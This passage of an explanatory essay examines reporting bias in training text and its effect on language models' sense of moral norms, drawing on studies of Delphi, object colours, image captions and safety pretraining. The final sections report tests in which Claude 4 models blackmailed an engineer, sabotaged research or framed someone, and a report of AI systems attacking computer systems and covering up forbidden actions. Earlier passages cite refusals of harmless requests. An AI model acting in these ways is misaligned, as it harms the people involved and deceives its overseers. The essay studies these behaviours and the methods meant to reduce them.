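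Delphi's wording supports the main objection. "It's wrong" is a moral verdict, whereas "most of the people we asked would call it wrong" is a description that lets readers ask who those people were. According to Jiang and colleagues, they were mainly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Delphi accordingly judged it normal to eat with the left hand in India, where many people find this offensive.

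In their 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a system for predicting the judgments of American participants. They publish the Norm Bank without endorsing its contents and acknowledge that Delphi isn't ready to guide anyone's moral decisions. They still defend learning from examples, arguing that researchers who start from a few general principles have to rely more on their own values than researchers who collect many people's judgments of simple cases. They accept that complete neutrality may be impossible, and now favour combining collected judgments with principles that can correct shared prejudices.

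That combination makes the word "descriptive" harder to defend, because researchers have to decide which shared judgments count as prejudices. The objection is weaker for norm corpora used for research. Researchers can use a dataset of what American workers approve of to check whether a model has missed norms these workers take for granted, without treating the workers' approval as the final authority on morality.

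### Whose norms do models match?

Galarnyk and colleagues compared 11 assistants, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, with different groups among the 100 American workers who had labelled the 400 rules. They asked each assistant what portion of people would probably agree with each rule, and gave it the same five options as the workers. They measured the distance between an assistant and a group as the number of steps, from 0 to 4, between the assistant's answer and the group's most common answer, averaged over the rules.

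Nine of the 11 assistants were closest to workers under 30, and the other two to workers in their thirties. Eight were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000 a year. Galarnyk and colleagues conclude that the assistants align best with younger, wealthier adults. The evidence is fairly consistent on age but weaker on wealth, since the other three assistants were closest to people earning under $30,000. All 11 were also closest to people who had never married and had no children, the largest groups in their categories. A few unusual people have less effect on the most common answer in a large group, so group size might account for part of this result.

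The study also gives results for each source of the rules. The table shows the distance from the workers as a whole, averaged over the 11 assistants, for three versions of the prompt.

| Source of the rules | Options only | Options with descriptions | Descriptions in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/confessions | 0.97 | 1.07 | 0.78 |
| r/AmITheAsshole | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.75 |
| Dear Abby | 1.06 | 1.17 | 0.87 |
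| ROCStories | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.72 |

The models did worst on the rules from Dear Abby. They did about as well on the rules from everyday stories as on those from Reddit, or slightly better. If models understood norms mainly through accounts of trouble, one might have expected them to do worst on the everyday stories. But these differences are small compared with the effect of the prompt. Adding descriptions of the options raised the average distance for the smallest Llama model from 0.79 to 2.46.

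Refusals also affect the distances, because Galarnyk and colleagues scored each one 4, the maximum. The largest Llama model refused to estimate how many people agree that it's normal for married couples to have sex, apparently because it associated the question with the abuse of minors. Very few people would dispute this norm, so the refusal is more likely to come from safety training than from a gap in the training text.

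The distances don't show whether a model overestimated or underestimated agreement, which limits their use for studying reporting bias. A model trained mostly on text about disputes might underestimate how many people accept an ordinary norm, for instance by answering 50% where workers answered over 90%. A model that overestimated agreement by two steps would get the same score. Galarnyk and colleagues already have the answers needed to tell these errors apart. Subtracting the workers' answers from the models' and keeping the sign would show whether models rate settled norms as more controversial than people do.

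## Changing the training text: more of it, or different text

Even the 1.7 million short judgments used to train Delphi are a tiny amount of text compared with the trillions of tokens in a pre-training corpus. To correct reporting bias, a developer could instead change the main training text by adding more of the same, deleting some of it or writing something new. Adding more is the easiest, and developers do it anyway. It doesn't change the proportions of the corpus, but a larger model might be better at inferring what writers leave unsaid.

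### The colour of a banana

*Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested this with the colours of 521 everyday objects. Books mention green bananas more often than yellow ones, and the small model RoBERTa gives "green" as the colour of most bananas. The researchers gave larger models prompts such as "It is known that most bananas have the color" and compared the probabilities the models assigned to 11 colour words as the next word. A model was right if it gave the highest probability to the colour people considered most typical.

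The most relevant objects are the 198 with only one typical colour, such as carrots, because writers have little reason to mention the colour. Choosing the colour that most often precedes the object's name in Google's collection of books gives the right answer for 43.9% of them. The table shows how often the models were right, with and without five worked examples in the prompt. The sizes of the GPT-3 models are outside estimates.

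| Model | Parameters | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 350 million | 20.2% | 19.7% |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 1.3 billion | 30.8% | 32.3% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 6.7 billion | 39.9% | 53.5% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 billion | 71.2% | 82.3% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 34.8% | 53.0% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 44.4% | 73.2% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 53.0% | 80.8% |

The largest models did far better than the word counts, and they did so without reproducing those counts more closely than smaller models did. Across all 521 objects, with five examples, the correlation between PaLM's answers and people's judgments rose from 0.53 in the smallest version to 0.66 in the largest, while the correlation with the word counts fell slightly, from 0.62 to 0.60.

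The prompt mattered as well as the model's size. Without examples, the largest PaLM scored 42.6% across all the objects, slightly less than a version of Google's T5 model with 3 billion parameters. Five examples can't teach a model the colours of nearly 200 other objects, so PaLM must already have had much of the information that it failed to use without them. A prompt without examples can therefore make a model look more biased than it is, which is another reason for caution about Shwartz and Choi's figures for murder and breathing.

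Liu and colleagues don't know how the large models learned typical colours despite the word counts. The models may have learned from longer passages, such as one saying that bananas turn yellow as they ripen, which the counts miss because they cover only phrases of two or three words. The models may also have learned that writers use "most" for typical cases and rarely combine it with an unusual colour. In either case, the information was in the text, though not in the most frequent word pairs.

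### What captions leave out

Kamath and colleagues reached a much less encouraging conclusion about models trained on images and their captions. They looked at four things that people seldom put in captions: where objects are relative to each other, what happened before or after, how many objects there are, and what is absent. For example, people captioning a picture of a dog and a cat rarely mention that it contains no birds.

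Their main test of scale used 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions from the web. The versions differed in size and were trained on between 80 million and 2 billion captioned images. Each version had to choose the right caption for a picture. The table compares a small version with a much larger one, and with a small one whose training data also included captions translated from other languages.

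| What the caption describes | Guessing | Small version | Much larger version | Small version with translated captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 25.0% | 30.6% | 26.0% | 27.4% |
| Before or after | 50.0% | 58.5% | 59.0% | 51.5% |
| Number | 11.1% | 43.4% | 60.0% | 23.3% |
| Absence | 25.0% | 11.5% | 13.2% | 15.5% |

People got everything right. The models improved much with scale only on counting, and Kamath and colleagues estimate that reaching human accuracy even on that would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. The scores for absence are below chance because the models ignored the word "not". Three of the four captions in each question negated something visible in the picture, such as "not red" for a red car, so a model that ignores "not" will choose one of those.

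Kamath and colleagues take the result for translated captions as evidence that speakers of all languages leave out the same things. This is plausible, but the drop in counting needs another explanation, since adding foreign captions shouldn't make a model so much worse at counting. One possibility is that the counting pictures came from the English training data, which may have favoured the model trained on that data alone.

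The other models tested did better. LLaVA-1.5, which writes answers instead of matching captions, improved from 37.6% to 61.7% on position when its size nearly doubled, but hardly improved on the other three. OpenAI's o1 scored 97.6% on position, 97.0% on before and after, 88.2% on number and 64.7% on absence. OpenAI doesn't publish the training data, so outsiders can't tell whether scale or deliberately collected data made the difference. The newest models tested date from 2024, and current ones may well do better.

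### Why the results differ, and which one norms resemble

Kamath and colleagues explain that colour is an easier case because black looks much the same on a shoe and on a horse, so a model that has seen many black things can recognise a black horse even if captions seldom mention one. But "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam", so learning one teaches a model little about the other.

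The two kinds of model also learn differently. OpenCLIP only has to pick out the right caption from a batch, and it can usually do that from the most conspicuous objects in the picture, so ignoring "left of" or "not" barely affects its accuracy. A model that predicts text has to give a probability to every word, including "not", and becomes less accurate if it ignores how the word affects the rest of the sentence. It also trains on books and articles, which have far more room than captions for explanations, contradictions and asides.

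In this respect, unstated norms resemble colours, because language models learn them from texts long enough to include apologies and excuses. Broad norms also carry over quite well from one case to another, since cruelty to a child in a playground is much like cruelty to a child at school.

Applying a norm is often more like handling "before" and "after". Keeping a secret about a surprise party is kind, but keeping one about abuse may be a serious wrong. A model can't work out the difference just by combining what it has learned about secrets with what it has learned about parties. Scale will therefore probably help sooner with the general rule than with its exceptions and unusual applications. Neither study tested moral norms, however, so this is only an argument from analogy.

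The colour test roughly measures default expectations, such as what colour a thing is assumed to be when nobody says. It is a much weaker guide to how often people act morally, because a model can get full marks by ranking yellow as the most typical colour for bananas, even if it can't estimate whether 60% or 95% of bananas are yellow.

### Asking people for what they leave out

If people leave information out because nobody asked for it, a developer can ask for it. Kamath and colleagues paid workers to caption the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions. Three sets came from existing datasets, and the researchers wrote the fourth to request all four kinds of information. The table shows how many captions out of 100 contained each kind.

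| Instructions | Position | Number | Absence | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO: no request for any of the four | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5: asks for numbers and positions | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| PixMo: asks for numbers and positions | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| The researchers' own: asks for all four | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

Workers mostly supplied what the instructions asked for and little else. Requiring longer captions did not have the same effect as asking for specific information. When the researchers used the COCO instructions but required at least 50 words, workers mentioned positions and numbers about twice as often, but still never mentioned absence or what came before or after.

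To test whether such text improves a model, Kamath and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 further on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, the same share as in the captions written to their own instructions. The model's counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after training on the same amount of ordinary data, about 7% of which involved counting. The extra counting data therefore added less than four percentage points, and the model remained far below human accuracy. Because the counting examples came from an existing dataset of questions, the experiment tested the proportion of counting and not the new captions themselves.

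Forbes and colleagues used the same approach to collect norms for Social Chemistry 101, but instructions could also ask for ordinary conduct. A developer could ask people to describe a working day, including the promises they kept, the money they didn't take and the things they returned. Such text would correct moral frequency more directly than anything in the existing norm corpora, provided that the writers also recorded their lapses and the developer used enough of it to affect the proportions. It would do less for severity, since a day without wrongs contains no wrongs to compare. The results on captions also suggest that the instructions would need to name each kind of conduct, because asking about promises may not produce anything about honesty with money.

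Having a language model write the text would be much cheaper, but the model may have the same bias. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training data. Kamath and colleagues found number words in 12.4% of that data but estimated that only 6.0% of it involved real counting. Many of its statements about number and position were false, including some that put an object on the wrong side of another. With moral text, a model asked to describe an ordinary day at a bank might similarly add a fraud or leave out temptation.

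### Rewriting harmful web pages

Some developers accept this risk and use a model to add moral context to text that lacks it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5. They then had a small Llama model rewrite the pages that scored 1 to 3 in formats such as podcasts and classroom lessons. The rewrites kept the facts but explained what was wrong or dangerous about the content. The resulting collection has more than 100 billion tokens.

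One of the original pages shows a postcard of the lynching of three Black men in Duluth, Minnesota, in 1920. The page describes where the bodies are and adds that such postcards were popular souvenirs. It doesn't say that lynching was wrong, presumably because its author expected every reader to know. The rewritten version makes the moral judgment explicit. A child asks about the picture, and a parent explains that the people who did this hurt others out of racism and that everyone deserves to be treated with kindness.

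For pages that scored 4 or 5, Maini and colleagues instead generated conversations in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and explains why. They then had the Llama model turn these conversations into educational articles, which they call moral education data.

The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this text. All the models then received the same post-training, which included safety examples, and afterwards almost never complied with harmful requests. The differences between the models became clear only when the researchers trained them a little further on school mathematics, which can weaken earlier safety training. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests after the mathematics training.

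| Text used in pre-training | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| Unaltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a harmfulness score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Those pages and the rewritten ones | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education data added | 20.0% |

Moral education reduced compliance by 5.1 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for the refusals and 10.2 for the rewritten pages. These figures don't support Maini and colleagues' claim that moral education brought the largest gain. Compliance was lowest after moral education was added, but it was the last of three additions. The moral education articles also came from the refusals and covered the same harms, so part of their effect could be further practice at refusing. In a separate step, the researchers marked harmful passages with a warning tag during pre-training and had the model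 avoid continuations likely to lead to the tag, which reduced compliance to about 8%.

All of these figures measure how the models behave. Nobody asked the models how common lynching was, how grave it is compared with other crimes, or what they would assume about a stranger. Rewriting probably does little to correct a model's sense of how common wrongdoing is, because a page about a lynching is still about a lynching after a parent has explained it, and rewriting adds no pages about uneventful days in Duluth. Its effect on a model's sense of severity could go either way. The model might learn why the gravest wrongs are grave, or, if everything with a score above 0 has the same tone of concern, it might learn to treat minor matters as serious.

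The closest thing to a test of the second possibility used 300 harmless requests on subjects that sound harmful. A model that had become too suspicious should refuse more of them. Maini and colleagues report in their results that the safety-trained models were no less helpful on these requests, but in their introduction they mention unnecessary refusals as a modest drawback.

### Why deleting the wrongs doesn't work

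Filtering wrongdoing out of the training text may make a model less safe. In the comparison by Maini and colleagues, the model trained only on the safest pages complied with more harmful requests than the one trained on unaltered web text. Their explanation is that a model can't learn how to respond to harmful material if its training text contains none. A difference of five points in one small model is modest evidence, and the filter removed pages on sensitive subjects in general, not just accounts of people doing wrong. But the explanation is plausible, because deleting accounts of wrongdoing also deletes the apologies and excuses that show it was wrong.

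Deleting reports of wrongdoing can correct a model's estimate of how often people do wrong, but it also removes evidence of how serious those wrongs are. In the invented example of a million promises, there are 1,000 reports of broken promises and 99 of kept ones. To match the real rate of 1% broken, an editor would have to delete 999 of the reports of broken promises. A model trained on the result could get the frequency right, but it would have only one case from which to learn what a broken promise does to people, which excuses they accept and which kinds of promise matter most.

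Adding reports of kept promises avoids this problem but takes a great deal of text. If the corpus still included all 1,000 reports of broken promises, it would need 99,000 reports of kept ones, about a thousand times as many as people wrote unprompted.

### Advice, a constitution and stories about good AIs

Anthropic has changed its training text to address a narrower problem. In tests, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime when a fictional scenario gave them a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that post-training hadn't covered such situations, so the models relied on what they had learned in pre-training about how AIs behave. They think much of this came from science fiction, in which AIs often turn against people.

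The cause is similar to that of reporting bias, because an AI that does its job and accepts being switched off makes a dull story, just as a kept promise does. It isn't strictly reporting bias, since most of those stories were written before there were any such AIs to misreport. Kutasov and colleagues also have some evidence for their explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if post-training had mainly changed the model's assumptions about Claude and not those about other AIs.

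The researchers first trained on about 10,000 scenarios much like the tests, in which the assistant did nothing wrong. This reduced misconduct across the three tests only from 22% to 15%. Adding more reasoning about ethics to the assistant's answers lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much text lowered it to about 1%. They got the same result with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million by using conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Most of the effect depended on a final step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

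The advice also helped beyond the tests. Training on scenarios like the tests improved the test results but not the results of separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best on an older version of those audits. This suggests that a model learns more from explanations of why an act is wrong than from examples of an assistant not doing it. Adding thousands of uneventful good deeds to the training text might therefore do little to correct reporting bias if nobody in the text explains or notices them.

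Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change the expectations themselves by training models on generated documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which an AI behaves well. None of the stories involved blackmail, and many were no more dramatic than a difficult conversation. Training on both the documents and the stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a further experiment, the advantage of training on constitution documents persisted after reinforcement learning.

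Kutasov and colleagues describe the stories as updating the model's prior expectations about AI behaviour, which would mean the stories correct those defaults. But they infer this from the model's behaviour, and the stories also narrate the character's reasons for each decision, so a model might learn how to think through a dilemma without changing its view of what AIs usually do. The researchers aren't sure which features of the stories matter. After training on the constitution, the models still gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so the new character had not fully replaced what was there before.

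A more direct test would give a model the opening of a story about an unnamed AI that discovers an engineer's affair, and count how often the model continues it with blackmail before and after the training. Replacing the AI with a human clerk would show whether the change extends to people. There is no strong reason to expect this, since the stories are about how AIs behave. They also contain nothing to correct a model's estimate of how often people lie or its ranking of lying against theft.

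Later experience at Anthropic suggests that even the change in conduct may not extend far. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. By then, Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues compared training methods with one another on a limited set of tests, and even the method that generalised best may not generalise far.

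Lindsey adds that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so tests that rely on what a model writes may miss more of what causes its behaviour. His team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal state directly. Researchers could use such methods on a model before and after it trains on stories of well-behaved AIs, as Wu and Shi did with malice in Gemma, to see whether the stories changed what the model expects or only what it does.
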